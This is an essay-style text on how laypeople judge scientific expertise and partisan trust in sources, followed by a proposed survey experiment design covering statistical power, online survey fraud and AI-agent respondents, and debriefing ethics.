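If the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second fraction is 1, and the second expert adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru and each of three independent experts are four times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. The three experts together have a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while the guru has a ratio of 4, even with a thousand followers. If the experts say yes and the guru and his followers say no, the odds are 64 to 4 in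 the experts' favour, and a novice who began at 50% should be about 94% sure that the experts are right.

Goldman would therefore not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on the opinions of their leaders. But he assumes the novice knows roughly what most philosophers know about how the two groups form their beliefs, which Carl may not know.

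Carl can also look up what field the author's doctorate is in. Most creationists with academic credentials earned them in fields unrelated to evolutionary biology, according to De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*. Anderson's ranking puts such an author well below a palaeontologist who publishes research on fossils.

A source's interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But in Carl's case, the author earns money from his book and the palaeontologist needs grants and a reputation, so comparing their interests probably won't settle much.

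Track records are more useful when people can easily check whether a prediction came true. Hardly anyone can calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomers were right. Evolutionary biologists have made predictions like this too. In 2004, Neil Shubin's team found a fossil fish with limb-like fins in Arctic Canada, where they were searching because the rocks were the right age for such an animal. Carl can see the fins in a photograph, but he has to trust geologists about the age of the rocks.

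By the end of the evening, Carl has better reasons to believe the palaeontologist than to believe the author, mainly because she has done relevant research and her field has made successful predictions. He doesn't yet understand the evidence for evolution, but he has a reason to defer to someone who does.

### Why these checks may fail

This only works if Carl trusts what he finds. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use such checks, but argues that using them well in a lasting dispute takes expertise they lack. A well-prepared author will have an answer about the whales, and Carl can't judge whether it is good. He also can't easily judge whether biologists agree too readily with one another, because all scientists rely on colleagues' work and only someone who knows the field can say how much reliance is too much.

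People can also imitate the signs of expertise. Levy notes that opponents of climate science have set up their own institutions and prizes. They have also had allies with excellent credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Anderson treats leading such bodies or being elected to them as a sign of the highest expertise, but only within the relevant field, and Seitz was a physicist. A layperson might not notice that his expertise was in a different field, especially as some physicists do study the climate.

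Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes a related dilemma. If an expert is someone with a recognised position, laypeople can easily find experts but may have good reasons not to trust them. If an expert is someone who is reliably right, laypeople should trust experts but will struggle to find them. *When is it rational to distrust scientists* gives the example of Love Canal, a working-class American neighbourhood built on a chemical waste dump. Scientists repeatedly told residents that their homes were safe, and the residents were right to distrust them. Anderson herself allows that laypeople sometimes have relevant knowledge that scientists lack.

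The checks are still useful despite these objections. Suppose 90% of reliable experts on a question have a doctorate in the right field, but only 30% of unreliable ones do. Learning that someone has such a doctorate should raise Carl's confidence in them from 50% to 75%. If imitation doubles the share among unreliable experts to 60%, his confidence should still rise from 50% to 60%. In response to the worry about copying, Worsnip also mentions the reply that experts do at least some checking of each other's work, so their agreement is usually some evidence.

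Carl is much harder to help if he thinks universities give doctorates in biology only to people who have stopped thinking for themselves. Every check that depends on universities then counts against the palaeontologist. Levy concludes that the checks mostly let people extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones, and cannot help someone who started with the wrong sources.

### Good cues that mislead

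A reasonable person might start with the wrong sources even when judging speakers sensibly. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, argues that people on both sides look for competence and goodwill in a speaker, as even young children do. This makes sense, because an incompetent speaker may be mistaken and a hostile one may lie. People also treat shared politics or religion as a sign of goodwill, since someone with the same values is more likely to want the same things.

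Trust can be misplaced when accepting a scientific claim becomes a sign of belonging to one party. A climatologist who says that humans are warming the planet then sounds to Carl like a political opponent, however competent she seems. He and Ruth both defer to people who seem competent and friendly, but his source got the information from a lobbyist or a few dissenting scientists, while hers got it from mainstream climate scientists. Levy says that liberals are "epistemically luckier", and would be just as vulnerable if they lost their trust in science.

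Some evidence supports this account. Levy cites research in which corrections of false claims about Barack Obama's health care reforms persuaded both conservatives and liberals when a conservative made them. Both groups evidently paid attention to who was speaking, and for sensible reasons. Conservatives shared the speaker's values, while liberals could see that he was saying something inconvenient for his own side.

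Levy goes too far, though, when he says that scientific knowledge doesn't predict who rejects evolution. *No Missing Link* found that it does, so part of Carl's mistake may be that he knows too little biology.

The two camps may also use the cues to different degrees. In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, the same well-qualified author was shown taking either side. Anderson reports that 89% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert when he said global warming was a high risk, and 51% when he said it was a low risk. Among hierarchical individualists, the figures were 23% and 86%, a difference of 63 percentage points compared with 38 for the first group. Hierarchical individualists may simply have had firmer opinions about the climate, and another subject might produce the opposite pattern.

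### Believing in order to belong

Levy thinks people care whether a speaker belongs to their group because it helps them judge whether the speaker is telling the truth. De Cruz thinks they also accept testimony in order to belong. People who share their group's beliefs, even false ones, get on better with other members and are less likely to be punished or excluded.

She cites Solomon Asch's mid-twentieth-century experiments, in which people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. About a quarter of the participants always went along with the others, a quarter never did, and the rest sometimes did. In interviews afterwards, the participants were confident that the majority had been wrong. Those who went along had therefore said something they didn't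 believe, which is closer to identity expression than to deference. The experiments are good evidence that belonging affects what people say, but weaker evidence that it affects what they think.

De Cruz also cites a study of American news outlets with large Republican audiences, which found that most of their messages against climate science did not come from supposed scientific experts. She argues that if the audience cared only about the truth, these outlets would have used more people who at least looked like experts. But viewers may think a senator is competent or has taken scientific advice, so Levy's account could also explain the finding.

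In another study that De Cruz describes, Mormon students took introductory biology with either an openly religious professor or one who was not openly religious. The openly religious professor explained that the students' church doctrine was neutral on evolution. That professor's students finished with a better understanding of evolution and fewer creationist beliefs than the other group. Both Levy's account and De Cruz's could explain this, and the professors may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they taught.

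To separate the two accounts, De Cruz proposes comparing how much people believe an expert from their own group and an outside expert who seems equally competent and well-meaning. Levy's account predicts people will believe both equally, while hers predicts they will believe the outsider less. The researcher should also have some people answer privately and others in front of friends. If people report believing the outsider less only when friends are present, they are probably adjusting their answers rather than their beliefs.

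### Are partisans responsible for their sources?

Levy says it "is not an individual failing" when people like Carl end up with false beliefs. A critic could reply that Carl chose his radio host and keeps choosing him every day. Anderson's argument supports this reply, because if a few minutes on the web would show Carl that his host is unreliable, he has little excuse for not looking.

Anderson herself mostly blames people's surroundings. She thinks many Americans can judge who is trustworthy but are not inclined to, partly because they live among people who agree with them and partly because the media mislead them. In one analysis she cites, nearly 60% of articles on climate change in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether it was happening or what caused it, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland.

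There is also a limit to how much anyone can check. Levy (2022) points out in *In Trust We Trust* that people can't gain knowledge from testimony without some trust in speakers.

It seems fair to hold people responsible for checks that take little effort and need no expertise. If Carl's host admits that he invented a story about a vaccine, and Carl believes his next story just as readily, Carl is at fault. By the same standard, if Ruth has never checked her television channel, she has been as careless as Carl, even if most of what it tells her is true.

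### Two questions that need separate answers

Researchers and commentators often confuse the question of whether Ruth and Carl form their beliefs by the same process with the question of whether their sources are equally reliable. One source may be much better than the other even if the process is the same, and the better source's audience doesn't necessarily think more carefully.

Suppose Ruth and Carl both believe whichever commentator seems clever and shares their values. A researcher checks 100 scientific claims from each person's favourite programme. The results below are invented.

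| Subject | Correct claims on Ruth's channel | Correct claims on Carl's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and climate change | 36 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Modified food and nuclear power | 16 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Subjects no party disputes | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 71 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Ruth's channel is more reliable overall, although she and Carl chose their sources in the same way. In the first row, Ruth's channel was right 90% of the time and Carl's programme 30%. A researcher who looked only at that row might wrongly conclude that Carl's programme was worse on every subject.

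To compare how Ruth and Carl decide whom to trust, a researcher could show them unfamiliar speakers on a non-political subject, such as why bread goes stale. She would vary how competent and how friendly each speaker seems, then see whether Ruth's and Carl's trust changes equally. The researcher also has to decide how much detail to include when describing the process. Ruth and Carl both trust people who share their values, but if Ruth's channel names the scientists it relies on and Carl's host never does, Ruth can check what she hears in a way that Carl can't.

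Reliability needs a different test, in which specialists check each source's claims without knowing which source made them. Carl may object that the specialists are biased, so the researcher should include claims that everybody can now see were right or wrong, such as forecasts of how many people would go to hospital in a given month. Two people may also use very different processes and be equally likely to be right. This may be true of Ruth, who defers to a palaeontologist about whales, and her cousin, who has studied the fossils himself.

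### Being impressed and forgetting why

People may also have a good reason to trust scientists even if they can no longer say what it is. *The rational impression account of trust in science* argues that people can rationally trust science without knowing or understanding much of it. On this account, impressive findings lead people to trust scientists, and the trust remains after people forget the findings.

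Archaeologists can work out the age at which someone who died thousands of years ago stopped drinking breast milk. Mercier (2025) reports that people trusted archaeologists more after reading several findings like this, but quickly forgot most of what they had read. *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, by Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier, describes the two experiments behind this result, which involved 696 people in the UK.

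If this account is right, a quiz can make people's trust look less reasonable than it is. Someone who can't remember a single archaeological finding may still have learned that archaeologists can discover things she couldn't discover herself. Similarly, people can know a restaurant is good after forgetting what they ate there.

But a false finding can be as impressive as a true one, and the Einstein effect shows that people find even nonsense somewhat credible if it seems to come from a physicist. A researcher could test this by showing some people real findings and others equally impressive made-up ones. If both raise trust by the same amount, being impressed is a good guide only where journals and journalists have already removed most false claims.

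Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025), in *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States*, tested how far people's distrust of science extends. In four studies, they asked 782 Americans questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, told them the answer that scientists agree on, and asked whether they accepted it. On average, people accepted 95.1% of the answers. Those who said that they didn't trust science at all accepted 87.3%, and those who completely endorsed the theory that the Earth is flat accepted 87.2%. (One of the ten facts in the first three studies was that the Earth takes a year to go round the Sun. A believer in a flat Earth could have rejected it, accepted everything else and still reached 90%.)

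Many people already knew some of these facts, so they could accept them without trusting the researchers. The fourth study is more informative because it used obscure recent discoveries, such as the electric charge of the Higgs boson, and recruited only people who were against COVID-19 vaccines. They accepted 86% of the answers at first, and 91% after they had a chance to reconsider. People who reject what scientists say about vaccines evidently still defer to scientists on many other subjects.

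This fits Levy's view that trust breaks down over particular claims that have become political. But people give up nothing by accepting a fact about the Higgs boson, and some may have agreed just to be polite. The studies also didn't cover evolution, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would accept it after hearing that scientists agree.

Surveys of trust in science may also measure trust in the news outlets that report it. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) mentions a UK survey in which only 40% of people thought that the science information they hear is "generally true". The others may distrust the outlets more than they distrust the scientists.

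### Understanding science as an institution

People might judge scientists better if they understood how scientists check one another's work. Slater, Huxster and Bresticker, in *Understanding and Trusting Science*, propose measuring this understanding instead of relying on quizzes about scientific facts. They think most people picture science as the work of lone geniuses such as Galileo and Einstein, and know little about peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it. People with this picture may see agreement among scientists as a sign of conformity. They would have more reason to take that agreement seriously if they knew that scientists compete as well as cooperate, and can build their reputations by finding one another's mistakes.

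Slater and colleagues had not yet tested their hypothesis that this understanding is linked to trust. The link may not always hold, because a person who knows how science works also knows that grants can influence research and that journals prefer exciting results. A good measure should therefore not give points for admiring scientists.

One question could describe two groups of 20 laboratories, each group unanimous in its conclusion. In the first group, every laboratory ran its own experiment, and several had hoped to prove the others wrong, while in the second, all 20 relied on the same dataset. Ruth and Carl would have to say which agreement is stronger evidence and why, which they could do correctly whether or not they like scientists.

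### Scoring someone's choice of source

A researcher can combine these ideas in a short interview about a person's favoured source on a particular claim. The table gives one possible scoring system, out of 10 points.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does your source get its information? | Doesn't know | Names a person or organisation | Also explains how they could know |
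| What do most specialists think? | Doesn't know or is wrong | Knows | Also says whether they reached this view independently |
| What could your source gain by misleading you? | Can't think of anything | Names an interest | Also judges a rival source by the same standard |
| When was your source wrong? | Can't think of a case | Gives a real case | Also knows whether the source corrected it |
| How does your source answer its critics? | Doesn't know | Describes a real objection | Also describes the answer accurately |

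The researcher should report this score separately from the reliability of the source. Ruth might get 2 points for a channel that is right about evolution, and Carl 7 for an author who is wrong about it. Carl would have chosen his source more carefully than Ruth but had worse luck. To keep the marking fair, the researcher should remove the names of outlets and parties from the answers and have at least two people mark them independently.

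Talkative people will probably score higher in an interview, so the researcher should also give everyone a practical task. She could show them ten pairs of invented experts, in which one publishes research on the question and the other has a grander title in an unrelated field. In five pairs she hides the experts' conclusions, and in the other five the better-qualified expert says something the person rejects. If Carl picks the better-qualified expert in all five pairs with hidden conclusions but in only one of the others, he can recognise expertise but gives it little weight when he dislikes the conclusion. Some drop is reasonable if he was already fairly sure of his own view, so she should ask him beforehand how sure he is.

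## Combining the tests in one study

An interview can show how carefully Carl chose his radio host, but not whether he would drop a belief if the host did. An experiment with media outlets can test that, but it doesn't measure whether he knows the evidence. Two or three researchers with a modest budget could test both in the same people with three online surveys.

### The three surveys

The team recruits 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, because equal numbers make comparisons between the parties as precise as possible. It should identify people's party from what they told the survey company months earlier, because if the invitation asks for Republicans, some people will falsely claim to be Republicans to get the fee.

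In the first survey, people say which outlets they use and how much they trust each one. Then, for ten everyday subjects such as sport and the weather, they choose which of four outlets' reports to open. Carl may say he relies on his local newspaper but choose Fox's report for eight of the ten subjects. The team should treat the outlet he opens most as his favoured source, and one he distrusts and never opens as its rival. They should check later whether people whose choices contradict their answers behave differently from the others.

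The same survey measures understanding, acceptance and trust, with a separate score for each. The questions on understanding test whether people know why an observation supports a claim, not just what the claim is. People also guess how many members of their own party accept each claim.

A week later, in the second survey, everyone rates how likely seven claims are to be true, from 0 to 100. A computer then decides at random what each person reads about each claim:

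- Four claims come with a short article. It gives a strong or a weak argument and comes from the favoured or the rival outlet, with one claim for each combination.
- One claim comes with a sentence saying that specialists accept it, without their reasons.
- One comes with a poll result showing how many people in the person's own party accept it.
- One comes with nothing, for comparison.

People then rate the claims again and write down the best evidence they know for each. Four weeks later, in the third survey, they rate the claims once more and report what they remember.

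### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means that if an effect of a given size is real, 80% of such studies will give a statistically significant result. For a study to have that power, the true effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains what follows for a simple experiment in which each person gives one rating. Measured in standard deviations, the average effect of a better argument has a standard error of 2/√N, where N is the number of people. The interaction compares two such effects, each from only half the people, so its standard error is 4/√N. For an effect of size *d*, the number of people needed is

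- average effect: (2 × 2.8 / *d*)²
- interaction: (4 × 2.8 / *d*)²

Detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes 784 people, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes 3,136. The table applies this to the maize example, assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. In every row, a better argument adds 4 points on average.

| Gain from a better argument in a trusted outlet | Gain in a distrusted outlet | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
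|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 points (0.4) | 784 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 points (0.2) | 3,136 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 points (0.1) | 12,544 |

Suppose a team tests 784 people, enough to find the average effect, and estimates the interaction at zero. The margin of error is 1.96 × 4/√784 ≈ 0.28 standard deviations, or almost 6 points. This rules out the interaction in the first row but not the one in the second, where a good argument has three times as much effect on people if they trust the outlet. The team might report that trust makes no difference to how people treat arguments, even though its study was too small to show this.

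Many studies have too little power to detect interactions. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for an average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet and colleagues, 2023) examined 159 psychology studies and found a median power of 18% to detect a typical interaction. By contrast, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment on party leaders collected more than 22,000 opinions, so its failure to find an interaction is much more informative.

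Interactions found in small studies are also less likely to be real. Suppose researchers test 500 possible interactions, of which 100 are real. At the 5% significance level, about 20 of the other 400 will look real by chance. With 80% power, the researchers will also find 80 of the real ones, so 80% of their discoveries will be true. With 18% power, they will find only 18 of the real ones, and fewer than half of their discoveries will be true. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to help explain why only 8 of 41 interactions held up when other researchers repeated the studies, compared with 48 of 90 other effects.

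A small team can't afford 12,544 people, but it can get more out of each person. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six experiments with 13,163 Americans, asking for some people's opinions only once and for others' twice. In the three experiments most like this one, asking before and after cut the standard error by a median of 41%. It also shrank the effects by about 21%, perhaps because people like to be consistent. The number of people needed therefore falls to

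(0.59 / 0.79)² ≈ 56%

of the original number, or about 1,750 for an interaction of 0.2. The team can lose 250 of its 2,000 recruits and still have enough.

Each person also reads four articles. If people's changes of mind on different claims are unrelated, this is like having four times as many people, and the study could detect an interaction of 0.1. But one article may affect how people react to the next. For instance, a weak argument may look worse after a strong one. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the usual check for such carryover often misses it. They took data from a real experiment with an effect of 0.28 points and added a carryover of 0.20 points to one group, and the check found nothing. They recommend explaining why carryover should be about equal in each group, and calculating how large a difference in carryover would overturn the result.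 The team should also report the results for each person's first article alone, which no earlier article could have affected.

Asking for a rating beforehand may also distort the comparison between arguments and sources. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, asking first shrank the effect of party endorsements by 25–56%, but the effect of arguments about modified food by only 10–20%. These figures are imprecise, but if they are right, the study would make sources look less important than they are. Leaving out the first rating for some people would test this, but would make the estimates less precise.

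### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

The team should publish its decision rule before collecting any data. Otherwise it could call a 3-point effect large or small depending on whether it likes the result.

Suppose the researchers decide that effects under 2 points don't matter. An effect counts as present if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 2 points, and as absent if the whole interval is between −2 and 2. Any other result is undecided. With 1,800 people, the margins of error would be about 0.5 points for the effects of the argument and the outlet, 0.8 for those of the specialists and the party, and 1.1 for the interaction between argument and outlet.

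The table gives an invented result for each explanation, in points. The last two columns show changes from the claim that people read nothing about. For the party column, the team counts movement in the direction of the poll result, which is up for people who had guessed too low and down for people who had guessed too high.

| Result counts as | Better argument | Favoured outlet instead of rival | Specialists accept it | Own party's view |
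|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the evidence | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deference to experts | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Deference to a favoured source | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity expression | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| A mixture | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, people responded to the quality of the argument and ignored who made it. This should count as understanding only if those who changed their minds can explain why the evidence supports the claim. Otherwise, they may just have been impressed by an article that sounded scientific.

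The second row is easier to interpret because the sentence about specialists gave no reasons for people to assess. In the third row, people followed their own outlet but ignored specialists. If both had influenced them, they might have trusted the outlet only to report what specialists think. In that case, the team should ask them where they thought the article's information came from.

The fourth row could mean that people said what their party says, or that they sincerely think their party is usually right. To tell these apart, the team can offer a small prize for correctly predicting a result that people haven't seen, such as whether the animals in a published trial fell ill. If the poll changes Carl's rating of the claim but not his prediction, he is probably expressing his identity. If it changes both, he is probably deferring to his party.

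As in the maize example, the averages in the last row may combine different kinds of people. The team can check whether those who responded most to the better argument in their favoured outlet also responded most to it in the rival one. If 70% of people gain 10 points from a better argument and the rest gain nothing, the correlation between the two responses would be only about 0.07, because individual ratings are noisy. A study of 1,800 people would probably detect this, but one of 300 would not.

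If nothing moves people's ratings, the result supports none of the explanations. The team should apply the same rule, with the same 2-point limit, to Democrats and Republicans separately. The margins of error will be about 40% wider, so more results will be undecided. The team should also say in advance which differences between the two parties it will test. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025) warns that many such reported group differences have turned out false or exaggerated.

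### How the study can fail

Many online survey participants take surveys very often. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, the typical member of a randomly sampled panel had taken two surveys in the past month, compared with 30 or more on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. Frequent participants reacted to repeated questions much as others did, so experience alone may do little harm. Dishonesty is a bigger problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found people trading survey accounts on Facebook, and participants who were secretly in another country and spoke little English. The team can spot some of these people because the party or age they report changes between surveys.

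Estimates of how many survey answers come from AI vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on people they watched in person and on AI agents, programs that can fill in a survey by themselves. Five of the tests worked well, including one for typing that was unnaturally fast or regular and one that used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. On seven survey platforms, between 6% (Prolific) and 41% (Amazon's Mechanical Turk) of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

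Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found AI agents in at most 1% of responses from each provider except Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes a critic pointing out that outsiders can't check the study's detection tool. But Gordon's findings may not conflict with Zhang's. Some respondents who failed Zhang's tests may have been humans who pasted in text. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that researchers should count people who use AI for help separately from agents that answer alone.

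For this study, people who get help may be the greater danger, because a chatbot can explain the evidence for evolution far better than Ruth can. If most people score 4 out of 10 for understanding, and a tenth of the answers come from a chatbot that scores 10, the average rises to 4.6 and the highest scores are all the chatbot's. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI.

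*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling people clearly whether they may use AI, asking them afterwards whether they did, and recording their keystrokes. Blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk. Software that judges only the text is not enough to detect AI use. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that it did little better than chance when an AI imitated a whole person. The team could also phone 50 randomly chosen participants and ask them to explain the same evidence aloud. If their spoken answers are much worse than their written ones, the written scores are unreliable.

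The team should run these checks in the first survey, before anyone reads an article, because excluding people afterwards may remove more from one condition than another. Excluding people who don't believe that the outlet really published the article carries the same risk, so the team should ask about this at the end but keep the doubters in the main analysis. If doubt is much more common for one combination of argument and outlet, the results for that combination mean little.

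Participants may also have heard the arguments already. *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (Druckman and Leeper, 2012) argues that researchers pay too little attention to what happened before their experiments began. Suppose a strong argument shifts opinion by 8 points among people who hear it for the first time and has no effect on the rest. If three-quarters of participants already know it, the average effect is 2 points, and the team might conclude that people ignore evidence when most of them had already taken it into account. The team can underestimate the influence of a favoured outlet in the same way if its position is well known. Researchers should therefore ask in the first survey which arguments people have heard, and use recent findings in the articles where possible.

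Finally, only one camp may have much room to move towards accepting a claim. Suppose Democrats rate their belief in human-caused warming at 90 out of 100 and Republicans rate theirs at 40, and a good argument moves everyone a fifth of the way to 100. Democrats gain 2 points and Republicans gain 12, although both responded to the argument in the same way. The team should expect this problem if many people in one camp start near 0 or 100. It should compare the camps only on claims where both start at a similar level, and include some that Democrats doubt more than Republicans do.

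### Attributing articles to real outlets

The easiest way to run the experiment is to write an article saying that modified maize is safe and put Fox's name on it. This deceives the participants and may harm Fox if they later repeat or act on something it never published. An invented outlet would avoid harming anyone's reputation, but participants would not have built up trust in it over years of listening.

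A better solution is to use articles that the outlets have published. Rival outlets often carry the same news agency report, so the team can show identical text under either name without lying. It can also use a true but weak argument, such as the farmer whose cows stayed healthy, if both outlets have reported it. This limits the choice of claims, and finding the articles will take weeks. Where no such articles exist, the team can ask people how they would react if Fox reported the claim, though their predictions are weaker evidence than their actual reactions.

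If the team does invent an endorsement, it has to tell participants afterwards, which is called debriefing. The four-week follow-up makes the timing difficult. If the team debriefs people straight after the second survey, the third will partly measure the effect of the debriefing. If it waits, people spend a month believing something false about an outlet, and those who drop out (450 people, if a quarter of 1,800 didn't come back) may never learn the truth. The team should therefore debrief immediately wherever it has invented anything, and measure lasting effects only for the genuine articles. Delay would be hardest to defend for claims about vaccines or medicines, since someone might act on them in the meantime.

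In a good debriefing, the team names the outlet, tells participants that it did not publish the article, and describes what it has really said on the subject. The team also explains which argument was weak and why, and lets participants withdraw their answers. It should then ask them again what the outlet said, because some will have skimmed the explanation.

A study that uses only true claims can't show whether people would have believed false ones just as readily. The team could include a few false claims that outlets on both sides published by mistake and later corrected. The attribution would be genuine, and the debriefing could show people the outlet's correction.
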